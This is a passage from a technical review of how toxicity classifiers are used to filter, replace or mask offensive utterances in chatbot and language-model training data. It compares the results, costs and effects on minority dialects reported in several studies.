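Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more offensive utterances. If a stricter setting caught 60% of the offensive utterances and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about 71% of the flagged utterances would be offensive, but 16,000 offensive ones would go unflagged instead of 8,000. Which setting is better depends on what the developer plans to do with the flagged utterances. With either setting, it makes sense to have people check a few hundred flagged utterances and a larger sample of unflagged ones. In the original example, 1,000 unflagged utterances would contain only about nine offensive ones,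 so a small sample could easily miss them.

### Language models as judges

Large language models need far fewer examples than older classifiers to learn to detect offensive messages. Mozes and colleagues adapted Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model by training a short string of numbers to put in front of its input, leaving the model itself unchanged. With 2,000 examples, it reached an F1 of 95 on ordinary offensive messages and 91 on messages that people had written to fool a classifier. It scored 81 on Dinan and colleagues' conversational attacks, but only 70 on Xu and colleagues' adversarial dialogues. Xu and colleagues' own classifier did better on those dialogues, but they had trained it on about 69,000 utterances from the same collection.

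A more recent test suggests that language models can detect familiar kinds of harm very well and still fail on unfamiliar ones. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect unsafe chatbot replies. Each entry's score is the chance that it rates a random unsafe reply as riskier than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The winning team, which apparently fine-tuned language models on the competition's training data, scored 0.96 across eight languages but 0.48 on replies that might break a particular country's laws or customs. Llama Guard, Meta's ready-made safety model, scored 0.81 and 0.51 on the same two tests.

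The poor cultural score is limited evidence. Teams could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped label the cultural examples, and one person checked the test labels, so some labels may be wrong. "Unsafe" here meant mainly crime, self-harm and hate, which leaves out much ordinary rudeness. Still, a high score in several languages doesn't guarantee that a judge knows what people in each place find offensive.

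### The end of Perspective API

Perspective still works as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests in February and is not helping users move to another tool.

Results that rely on Perspective were already hard to compare over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving its versions fixed names. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of sentence openings used to test whether models continue them with toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored it, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark. A model could therefore appear to have become safer when only the scoring tool had changed.

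After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat the old tests on new text. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can at least compare new tools with it. None of the replacements they considered solves both problems, changing versions and unclear definitions. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and has many of the same faults. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Llama Guard lets developers write their own definition of harm, but they need to record the exact prompt as well as the model version.

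They also warn against using the same tool to filter training data and to grade the resulting model. A classifier that misses a certain kind of insult will leave it in the training data and miss it again when the model repeats it, so the model will look safer than it is.

### Why typicality is harder to score

A word list can't identify an untypical line. "That's right" is ordinary English, but it was the wrong thing for the robot quizmaster to say after a wrong answer. To judge typicality, a rater has to understand the situation and imagine what else someone might have said, and several quite different replies may be equally typical.

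People seem to agree less about typicality than about offensiveness. In Baheti and colleagues' later test of ways to control chatbot replies, two annotators agreed on whether a reply was offensive 92.3% of the time and on whether it was plausible 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.76 for offensiveness and only 0.40 for plausibility. Plausibility isn't quite the same as typicality, since an unusual reply can be plausible, but it is close enough to suggest that typicality scores will be noisy.

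Averages can also hide what raters meant. Nyberg and colleagues counted "nonsensical" as 0. On that scale, a line that three raters score 4 and two call nonsensical averages 2.4, the same as a line that gets three 2s and two 3s. The first line might be a good joke that two raters didn't get, whereas all five found the second a bit odd.

Automatic scoring does not yet clearly solve the problem. In the same 2025 competition, Mendonça and colleagues had language models rate whole conversations for ten qualities and compared the results with ratings from the students who had taken part. The best system, an 8-billion-parameter model with a simple prompt, had an average correlation of only 0.17 with the students' ratings. The correlation was 0.23 for relevance, which is probably the closest of the ten qualities to typicality. All the automatic systems also favoured a chatbot from the French company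 Mistral that the students had ranked much lower. Larger models' ratings may match people's more closely, but a developer would need to check this before using one to score typicality.

Typicality scores may also depend on who raters think is speaking. Raters who think a robot wrote a stiff or slightly irrelevant answer may expect less of it, and score it higher than if they thought a person had written it. A witty line could score lower, because it might seem odd coming from a robot. A simple test would be to show the same lines to two groups of raters, telling one that a person wrote them and the other that a robot did. If the scores differed, a developer could not safely combine typicality ratings from human conversations with ratings of a robot's lines.

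## Removing flagged utterances

The simplest way to use offensiveness scores is to delete every utterance that scores above a threshold before training. In most experiments since 2020, this made models less likely to produce offensive text. Filtering also makes models worse at recognising such text, and it removes harmless writing, including writing by and about minorities. A chatbot trained without any examples of abuse may also respond poorly when a user is abusive.

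### What to delete

Filtering with a word list takes the least computation. C4 is a collection of web pages from 2019 that developers have used to train many language models. Its makers deleted every page that contained even one word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, note that this also removes pages where the word is harmless.

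For DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues applied their phrase list only to the replies and left out many subreddits (Reddit's forums) that seemed likely to contain offensive material. This left 147 million conversations. The resulting model still sometimes produced toxic replies, so they released it without the code for generating text.

Xu and colleagues found in 2020 that preventing BlenderBot from generating words on a banned list only partly reduced its unsafe replies. A safety classifier flagged 10.0% of its replies to Reddit conversations before the ban and 9.1% or 7.9% afterwards, depending on the list. The model still produced unsafe replies using words that weren't banned.

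Filters can also remove whole sources. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this with the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources. They trained one model on all of it and each of the others with one kind of source missing. Leaving out books, about 7% of the text, reduced toxic output by an average of 6.2% across three measures. Leaving out the social category, about 1% of the text, made almost no difference, and leaving out Wikipedia increased toxic output by 4.2%. The books scored well for quality but contained far more profanity and sexual content than the other sources.

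The threshold matters too, and developers can't safely copy it from one project to another. Both teams filtered C4 with Perspective. Welbl and colleagues removed pages that scored above 0.2 and kept 85% of the collection. Longpre and colleagues used a more lenient threshold, 0.3, but kept only 61%. They started from a version of C4 that hadn't been through the word-list filter, which probably explains part of the difference. Jigsaw may also have changed Perspective between the two studies.

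### Utterance and author filtering on Reddit

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of filtering the Reddit conversations used to train a chatbot: utterance filtering, which checked both the context and the reply, and author filtering. BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), was too expensive to pretrain again for every method, so they trained models with 400 million parameters from scratch.

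There were two safety tests. The automatic one had a model continue 2,000 Reddit conversations and counted the replies that a safety classifier flagged. This sample is demanding, since the same classifier flagged 16.5% of the replies people wrote.

Their adversarial test used 180 dialogues from the collection, none of them in the classifiers' training data, in which crowdworkers goaded chatbots into saying something unsafe. Each model wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable. The comparison is fair because every model faced the same attacks, but the crowdworkers had aimed those attacks at other bots. During collection, the researchers noticed that workers succeeded more often later in a conversation, probably because they had found that particular bot's weaknesses. A determined user could therefore provoke more unsafe replies than this test suggests.

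The two filters gave these results on the automatic test:

| Filter | Reddit data kept | Flagged replies after pretraining | Flagged replies after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.9% | Not reported |
| Author | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Utterance | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

Before fine-tuning, utterance filtering worked much better than author filtering, even though it deleted less than half as much data. Xu and colleagues concluded that many otherwise civil people are occasionally offensive. Author filtering keeps these people's insults if no more than 12% of their posts are flagged, and it deletes even the harmless posts of anyone above that limit.

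The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the four cleaner sets of crowdworker conversations, and the difference disappeared. With 2,000 replies per model, a gap of less than about 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the results give no reason to prefer either filter at that stage.

It is unclear how much the filters still contributed, because there was no unfiltered model of the same size with the same fine-tuning. The nearest comparison is BlenderBot itself, where fine-tuning alone reduced flagged replies from 19.3% to 10.0%. The filtered models did better, but they were much smaller.

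Filtering did almost no measurable harm to conversational quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real replies, was 17.3 without a filter and 17.2 with either filter. Even the model that lost 70% of its training data did no worse. Removing the text might have hurt a larger model more.

Neither filtered model was given the adversarial test. The closest evidence comes from DialoGPT, whose replies were acceptable 52.8% of the time, or 61.7% when the researchers made it write longer ones. GPT-2, whose makers had apparently not filtered its data for offensive language, scored 59.4%. With only 180 replies per model, differences of up to about 10 points could be chance, so DialoGPT's filter gave no detectable protection. But that filter was weak, since it relied on lists of phrases and forums. A filter based on a good classifier might have done better.

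Fine-tuning BlenderBot on clean conversations roughly halved its flagged replies in the automatic test, which reflects ordinary conversation. It did not help when the bot was deliberately provoked, as its share of acceptable replies went from 57.2% to 55.0%.

### Models that have never seen abuse

The main objection to filtering, raised by Xu and colleagues, is that a model trained without examples of abuse may not be able to answer it well, or may repeat it. Models also tend to agree with people. Abuse is common in conversations with bots. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison by Hill and colleagues, which found almost thirty times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to each other.

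DialoGPT can agree with offensive remarks and approve of theft. When someone said they made fun of old people for being gross, it answered, "They are gross." When someone else described going to the park to steal things, it answered, "That sounds like fun."

However, BlenderBot also agreed in both cases, even though nobody had filtered its Reddit data for offensive language. A chatbot needs examples of good replies to abuse. Exposure to abuse alone isn't enough, especially on Reddit, where replies often agree with offensive comments.

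Utterance filtering can remove examples in which a clean reply follows an offensive message. If a classifier flagged 16.5% of contexts and 16.5% of replies, independently of each other, dropping every example with a flag on either side would delete 30% of the data, the same share that Xu and colleagues lost. Nearly half of the deleted examples would have clean replies. The true share of clean replies is probably lower, because offensive comments tend to attract offensive replies. A developer could keep the clean replies by filtering on the reply alone, but a classifier that ignored the context would also keep replies that are offensive only in context, such as "That sounds like fun" in response to an offensive suggestion.

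Welbl and colleagues measured how well filtering works when the input is toxic. They trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on all of C4 and one on each of three filtered versions, then had each model continue each sentence opening from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Pages removed | C4 kept | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
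|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

The strictest filter reduced toxic output by three quarters when the model wrote freely, but only by about half when it continued a toxic opening. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, so the improvement wasn't just due to using Perspective for both filtering and grading.

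Screening the output worked better than filtering the training data. The unfiltered model's toxicity rate on toxic openings fell from 87% to 31% when a separate classifier checked up to four attempts at each continuation and chose the least toxic. Adding the strictest training filter lowered the rate to 8%. Screening also did well in Xu and colleagues' adversarial test. With their best classifier checking both sides of the conversation, 94.4% of BlenderBot's replies were acceptable.

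A developer who controls the deployed chatbot can therefore get more from screening with a classifier, without deleting any training data. But if the developer releases the model for download, anyone can remove the classifier, while the effects of filtering stay in the model.

Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, tried a compromise at the chatbot company Chai. They left the pretraining data alone, so the model would have seen offensive language, and filtered only the fine-tuning data, which consisted of corrections that users had made to the bot's replies. They trained one model on all the corrections and another only on those that passed OpenAI's moderation tool. A different classifier gave the filtered model's replies an average safety score of 70.2%, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered one.

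Users seemed to prefer the unfiltered model. The share who returned after 30 days was 27.6% higher than for Chai's original model, compared with 20.6% higher for the filtered one. It was 34.5% higher when Chai combined the unfiltered model with a moderation layer that rejected unsafe user responses. The unfiltered model also had more training data, which may partly explain its popularity. Lu and colleagues don't say how many users were in each group, and they didn't test any of the models under deliberate attack. Xu and colleagues warn against cleaning only the fine-tuning data, because the model can still use offensive language it learned before fine-tuning.

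### Weaker recognition of toxic text

A model trained on little toxic text is worse at identifying it. Welbl and colleagues trained one small toxicity classifier on the internal activity of their unfiltered model and another on that of their most heavily filtered model. The first had an F1 score of 0.78, and the second 0.73.

Longpre and colleagues found the same pattern in 1.5-billion-parameter models. They removed pages from C4 at five Perspective thresholds, pretrained a model on each version, and then fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples to recognise toxic text. The models pretrained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it, so fine-tuning had not made up for what was missing from pretraining.

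They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores. The model trained on the remaining, more toxic pages was the best at recognising toxicity on every dataset. They recommend this filter to anyone building a moderation tool.

Heavy filtering also made the models worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Removing 2% of the data had almost no effect on average performance, while removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that having less data could explain the drop. However, they also filtered C4 for quality, using a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites, and performance rose by 0.7% even though they removed more than half the collection. The effect therefore appears to depend on which pages are removed as well as how many.

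The quality filter also made the models produce more toxic text. Books may be part of the reason, since they score high for quality but often contain strong language. Removing low-quality text therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less offensive.

The strictest filter in Welbl and colleagues' experiment did more general damage. The model trained on the filtered data predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its loss rose by 34% on the most toxic pages and 7% on the least toxic. Human raters still found its writing about as grammatical and comprehensible as without the filter.

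More recent work suggests that filtering is better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment with open models, removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. It reports that the models lacked the dangerous knowledge and that teaching it to them through retraining was hard. Filtering out toxic and generally harmful text did not give the same lasting protection against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. One explanation the paper discusses is that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. A model can agree with an insult without knowing anything about insults, whereas explaining how to grow a pathogen requires knowledge that filtering can remove.

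### Text by and about minorities

When a classifier flags harmless text, filtering removes that text from the model's training data. Classifiers flag African American English too often, as noted earlier, and this error therefore affects the finished model as well as the scores.

Welbl and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by comparing the loss of their filtered and unfiltered models on the same text, where a higher loss means worse prediction. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering increased the loss more on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering increased the loss most on that text.

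Filtering similarly widened a gap between dialects. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 for tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. African American English made up only 0.07% of the documents in C4 to begin with.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same problem for other methods of reducing toxicity, including fine-tuning on non-toxic text and using a classifier to steer what the model writes. The models became worse at continuing text in African American English, and stronger versions of the methods made them worse still. The paper traces the problem to biased examples in the classifiers' training data, and argues that such models put pressure on people to change how they write or hide who they are.

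Filtering also made automatic toxicity scores less reliable. After strong filtering, human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective rated as very toxic to be harmless. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who tried to lower the scores further could end up mainly removing mentions of gay people.

The automatic scores were misleading about dialect too. Perspective rated the filtered model as more toxic when it continued tweets in African American English than when it continued the other tweets (22% compared with 14% on the 25-attempt measure). Human raters found no clear difference, but they rated only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, so they could have missed a small one.

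Better classifiers should reduce this harm, and Welbl and colleagues say the trade-off isn't inevitable. Until then, a developer can compare how much text a filter deletes from each dialect or about each group, and have people check a sample before training starts.

### Removing single tokens

Deleting smaller pieces of text would save more of the harmless material around them. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by trying to keep models from learning medicine. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects, which their models were too small to learn well enough for a useful test. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

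The document filter deleted whole pages that a classifier had marked as medical. The token filter judged each token using the text on both sides of it, so a page about hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella in passing could keep most of its text. One version of the token filter masked the loss on flagged tokens, and another removed them, replacing each with a blank placeholder.

Token filtering removed more medical knowledge than document filtering did for the same damage to neighbouring subjects such as biology. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

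Rathi and Radford then checked whether developers could still control such a model when users asked about medicine. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and its refusals of ordinary requests did not noticeably increase. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

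The model trained with token removal had learned very little medicine but was better at refusing medical questions. This partly answers the objection that a model has to learn about a subject before it can respond to it properly. Token removal also addresses a practical complaint about filtering, because it doesn't discard whole pages over a few words.

The result probably doesn't extend to offensive language. Rathi and Radford explain that a model that has never trained on medical vocabulary can learn to refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar words, but most of the words in toxic language also appear in harmless text. A model trained on the filtered data has still seen these words, so it has to recognise toxic uses of them that the filter removed.

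They found some support for this explanation within medicine. Simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical text from other text almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model's. But they had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar to the filtered models. The classifiers could apparently use unfamiliarity to identify medical text, but not to distinguish topics within medicine.

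It is difficult to train a chatbot not to answer an insult with "So are you!" because none of the words is offensive and all of them appear constantly in other sentences. A token filter could blank them out after an insult, but the model would still learn them elsewhere and could still combine them into this reply. The reply would contain no unfamiliar words to mark it as a bad one.

Another approach is to find training text that makes a model toxic, whether or not it looks offensive, and suppress its effect during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contribute to a model's output. The method reduced toxicity more than word-list filters or a common form of training on preference pairs did. Combined with other safety training, it produced models 10 to 30 times less toxic than models with no such measures.

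This could catch subtle or context-dependent material that a list would miss, but it wouldn't necessarily make a model better at dealing with abusive users. The resulting models lacked the internal patterns that safety-trained models often develop for rejecting toxic content, so they may still need examples of how to respond.

### What developers filter now

Rathi and Radford report that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Technical reports partly describe this filtering, but practices differ and the descriptions can be brief.

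*Apertus* (2025), which introduces a family of open multilingual models, trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. The classifiers' training examples covered bias based on origin, gender, sexuality, religion and ability, as well as violence and abuse.

Removing a fixed percentage of documents avoids having to find a comparable threshold for each language, but the amount removed doesn't depend on how much of the text is toxic. If only 1% of documents in a language were toxic, at least four fifths of those removed would be harmless. If 10% were toxic, at least half of the toxic documents would remain. The classifiers' training sets were half toxic and half non-toxic, so their scores wouldn't show how common toxic documents are in each language. People could estimate this by checking a random sample in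 each language.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger open model, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company filtered out sexually explicit and other "not safe for work" content and removed sensitive personal information. The report doesn't give a threshold for this step or the amount of text removed. Future filters will look for individual types of harm.

Reflection gives far more detail about its quality filters, which kept about 14% of its deduplicated English web text (6.7 trillion of 47.0 trillion tokens). In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, a quality filter made models more toxic. The same may not be true of Beam, because Reflection used different classifiers and a far larger model, but it would be worth testing.

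Reflection also filters replies during post-training. For each request in its safety data, a model writes several candidate answers, and another model discards any that comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The model can always write another answer, so deletion loses much less here than it did for Nyberg and colleagues, who had a small stock of human-written lines. Earlier turns in these conversations may still contain harmful content, so that the model can learn to recover and refuse further harmful requests.

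## Replacing flagged replies or keeping them out of the loss

Replacement, loss masking and the unlikelihood loss all keep hostile messages that filtering would delete from the training data, but don't train the model to produce the recorded replies. Researchers have tested replacement by having people try to provoke a chatbot. Most of the evidence for the other two methods comes from small models completing sentences.

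### Baking in a safe reply

Xu and colleagues called their 2020 version of replacement "baked-in" safety. A safety classifier checks each training example, and if it flags the last message in the context or the reply, a safe reply replaces the original. The developer needs the classifier only to prepare the data, so the finished chatbot runs without it.

"Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots" tests two kinds of safe reply as replacements for flagged ones. The first is a fixed apology in which the bot says it isn't sure what to say and thanks the person for sharing. The second offers to change the subject to a topic picked at random from 1,087 harmless ones. In one example, a person says they hate everyone and asks if that's acceptable, and the new reply suggests talking about Party City, a chain of party shops.

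This rule removes good replies as well as bad ones. If someone answers an insult calmly and sensibly, the classifier flags the insult and the rule removes the answer. The model sees many hostile messages but learns only one way to respond to them.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of reply matters. Xu and colleagues cite work by Chin and colleagues, who found that people enjoyed a bot more when it answered abuse with apology and sympathy than when it dodged or retaliated. They also cite Paranjape and colleagues, who measured whether users became abusive again and found that the most effective response was an evasion combined with a prompt involving the user's name. The choice of reply might therefore depend on whether a developer wants users to enjoy the conversation or mainly wants the abuse to stop.

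### How often to change the subject

Subject changes can easily displace ordinary conversation, especially when the training data is as hostile as Reddit. Xu and colleagues therefore kept the altered examples separate from the ordinary ones and used a weight to set how often training drew on the altered ones. The table shows the results when they fine-tuned BlenderBot with different weights and repeated the automatic test on Reddit conversations.

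| Weight on subject changes | Replies flagged as unsafe | Replies that changed the subject |
|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | 10.0% | Not reported |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% |

They chose the last version for human evaluation. It cut the share of flagged replies from 10.0% to 0.9% by changing the subject in two thirds of the conversations. The classifier had flagged about 30% of the Reddit training examples, so the model changed the subject more than twice as often as the rule would have. If none of the subject changes were flagged, about 2.7% of its other replies were flagged. That is still much lower than 10.0%, though the model may have changed the subject in the hardest conversations.

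The same method went wrong when they applied it to pretraining. They trained a model with 400 million parameters from scratch, replacing half of the flagged examples' replies with subject changes and discarding the other half to limit how much time the model spent on them. The classifier flagged only 0.05% of its replies. But it changed the subject so often, even in friendly conversation, that its F1 fell to 0.072, compared with 0.153 for a model without safety measures. (F1 here measures how many words a model's reply shares with the reply a person gave, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

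A likely reason is that all the subject changes use nearly the same sentence. If 30% of the examples had a flag, subject changes would make up about 18% of what remained. Even divided among 1,087 topics, that gives each complete reply a probability of about 1 in 6,000. An ordinary reply of twenty tokens can take so many forms that each one is usually far less probable. BlenderBot generates text by searching for a highly probable complete reply, so it favours a stock sentence even when most people would have said something else.

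Pretraining the model again would have been expensive, so Xu and colleagues fixed the problem during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the four clean sets of conversations alone restored the F1 to 0.187, but flagged replies rose to 13.2%, about twice the rate of the filtered models after the same fine-tuning. The reason for this difference isn't clear. Adding replies that change the subject to the fine-tuning data reduced flagged replies to 6.1%, and tripling their share reduced flagged replies to 0.2%, with the F1 still at 0.186. A developer who trains a model to give safe replies during pretraining therefore needs to include some in the data for every later stage. Anyone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it on ordinary conversations could accidentally remove the behaviour.

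### Baked-in replies and output screening under attack

In the adversarial test, fine-tuning BlenderBot on subject changes raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 75.6%. The alternative leaves the model unchanged and uses a classifier to check both the user's message and the model's draft reply. If the classifier flags either one, the system changes the subject. Xu and colleagues tested both approaches on the same 180 dialogues and counted how often each system changed the subject when people chatted with it normally.

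| Safety measure on BlenderBot | Acceptable replies under attack | Subject changes in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | None |
| Baked-in subject changes | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Screening with the standard classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Screening with a classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

Using the standard classifier to prepare training data achieved about two thirds of the improvement that came from using it to screen replies. The trained model has to learn from examples what the classifier flags, and it learns this imperfectly. It also has to assess a reply before writing it, whereas the classifier can screen the finished draft.

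Much of the remaining gap between 75.6% and 94.4% comes from the better classifier. Xu and colleagues didn't use that classifier to bake in replies, so the baked-in method could score higher than 75.6%. A version based on a different classifier reached 78.3%, but with so few dialogues the difference could be chance.

More evasion during training doesn't necessarily give better protection. A full-sized model trained with subject changes from the start of pretraining changed the subject in 97.2% of Reddit conversations, yet only 68.3% of its replies were acceptable under attack. It may have learned to associate evasion with the style of Reddit. It changed the subject only 0.4% of the time in friendly conversations between crowdworkers, and the attacks may have looked more like these conversations, since crowdworkers wrote them too.

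People noticed little loss of quality in ordinary conversation. When asked which bot they would prefer for a long conversation, crowdworkers chose the original BlenderBot over the version with subject changes by 54% to 46%, which is not a significant difference. They chose it over the version with the fixed apology by 60% to 40%, which is significant. But the bot with subject changes never used one in these friendly chats, so the comparison doesn't show how annoying they are. A person who makes a slightly rude joke might well stop talking to a bot that responds by suggesting an unrelated topic.

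### Rewriting the reply

A reply written to fit the conversation should be less jarring than a stock one. Language models have made such replies easy to produce, but the experiments directly on offensive chat replies are older and used much smaller models.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *SAFECONV*, tried to keep the harmless part of an offensive reply. They collected 160,000 Chinese dialogues from social media. Annotators marked the unsafe words in each of the 26,847 unsafe replies and wrote safe alternatives. In one example, someone wants to punch Bill for eating a doughnut, and the reply calls them a fool and tells them not to go to war over something so trivial. The safe alternative calls them "too impulsive" and keeps the advice.

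The offence is often concentrated in a few words. When the researchers hid the words that annotators had marked, a safety classifier switched from unsafe to safe on 96.7% of the replies it had flagged. When they instead hid words picked out by a model trained for the task, it switched on 85.8%. Deleting words isn't always enough. If someone asks for something delicious to eat and the reply recommends cockroaches, the whole reply has to change. In such cases, annotators often marked a complete clause or sentence.

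They then trained a model to rewrite unsafe replies and used it on the output of four chatbots. Rewriting reduced the number of replies that the classifier flagged by 60% to 68%. Further training, with a reward from the classifier for safe rewrites, raised this to between 80% and 86%. Human annotators broadly agreed, calling 92.6% of the original replies unsafe, 36.5% of the first rewrites and 9.7% of the later ones. A rewriter that couldn't see the conversation left more replies unsafe, as one would expect if the offence partly depends on context.

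Some failed rewrites copied the original, and others fixed only part of the problem. For example, the rewriter removed "stupid" from "He is such a stupid person", leaving "He is such a person", which is still irritating and no longer makes sense.

The rewritten replies read about as well as the originals. On five-point scales, fluency went from 3.27 to 3.25, coherence from 2.27 to 2.29, and informativeness from 2.85 to 2.75. These scores are for rewrites that had passed the classifier, so the worst failures may be missing. Zhang and colleagues argue that such replies are more engaging than stock ones, but they didn't have people compare the two. They applied the rewriter to the output of finished chatbots. A developer could run it over training data instead, though any insults the rewriter copied would then become training targets.

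A replacement can be worded entirely differently from the original reply. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals*, looked for a better reply elsewhere in the same data. Their method groups conversations by topic, then groups the replies within each topic by meaning. It favours replies from the largest groups, on the assumption that offensive replies are rare and varied and so end up in small ones. They then train a small language model to turn the original reply into the chosen one.

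This study does compare its method with stock replies, though only on automatic measures. When the researchers used Xu and colleagues' attack-trained classifier to find unsafe replies in a test set, substituting a stock reply made 78.0% of the set safe, and the study's method made 76.2% safe. For replies from two chatbots, the study's method was less safe than stock replies with BlenderBot (59.9% compared with 63.7%) and slightly safer with DialoGPT (76.0% compared with 73.7%). Its replies were more varied in all three cases.

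The method also raised the "engagingness" score on the original test set from 26.8 to 49.9, but that score came from a classifier trained to recognise positive sentiment. A cheerful remark would score higher than an apology whether or not people found it engaging. Replies written for the context probably read better than stock ones, but neither study shows this with human readers.

Choosing common replies is also risky when bad replies are common. Reddit users often agree with offensive comments, so the largest group of replies to a sexist joke could easily be those that agree with it. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem when they planted a marker word in customer-service dialogues to stand in for offensive language. In the more heavily contaminated data, one version of their method raised the share of dialogues in which a model produced the marker from 13.5% to 26.8%. A version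 that always chose from the largest group reduced that share to 2.5%.

### Reading the reply without learning to write it

Replacement needs a better reply for every flagged one. Loss masking needs only labels for the bad text, so it is easier to use on a large pretraining corpus. Wang and colleagues call their version SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. It gives each token xᵢ a label lᵢ, which is 1 if a classifier considers the token high-risk and 0 otherwise. The loss for a document is

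$$L = -\sum_i \left[ \mathbb{1}_{[l_i=1]}\, f(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \mathbb{1}_{[l_i=0]} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \right]$$

x₍<ᵢ₎ means all the tokens before xᵢ. 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition beside it is true and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms applies to each token. Low-risk tokens get the second term, which is the ordinary log-likelihood loss. High-risk tokens get f, which the developer chooses. Setting f to 0 gives loss masking, and setting it to log(1 − p) gives the unlikelihood loss.

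The high-risk tokens stay in the context under either choice. The model uses its internal representation of an insult to predict the harmless words that follow, so training improves that representation when doing so helps the prediction. The model can therefore learn what the insult means without being trained to produce it.

To test this, Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose makers had carefully filtered its training data for toxicity. They went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining, with about 5% of the text replaced by 212 million new tokens from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier scored each Reddit sentence, and nearly half of the Reddit tokens were in sentences it rated harmless. The table shows how each model's training used the Reddit text and how well the model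 later predicted new, non-toxic Reddit text (lower perplexity is better).

| Model | Harmless sentences (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless text only | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Loss masking | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
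| Unlikelihood | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

The SLUNG paper measured how well each model recognised toxicity by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Both SLUNG models did better than the model trained in the ordinary way on the same documents. The model trained only on the harmless sentences did no better than the original model, so the improvement came from seeing toxic text.

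To test generation, each model continued 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the results. Ordinary training produced the most toxic text, and both SLUNG models produced much less. The original OLMo produced the least, so SLUNG didn't entirely prevent an increase in toxic output. The SLUNG models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on instructions. In a smaller experiment with loss masking, adding more toxic text kept improving recognition, while toxic output rose much more slowly than under ordinary training.

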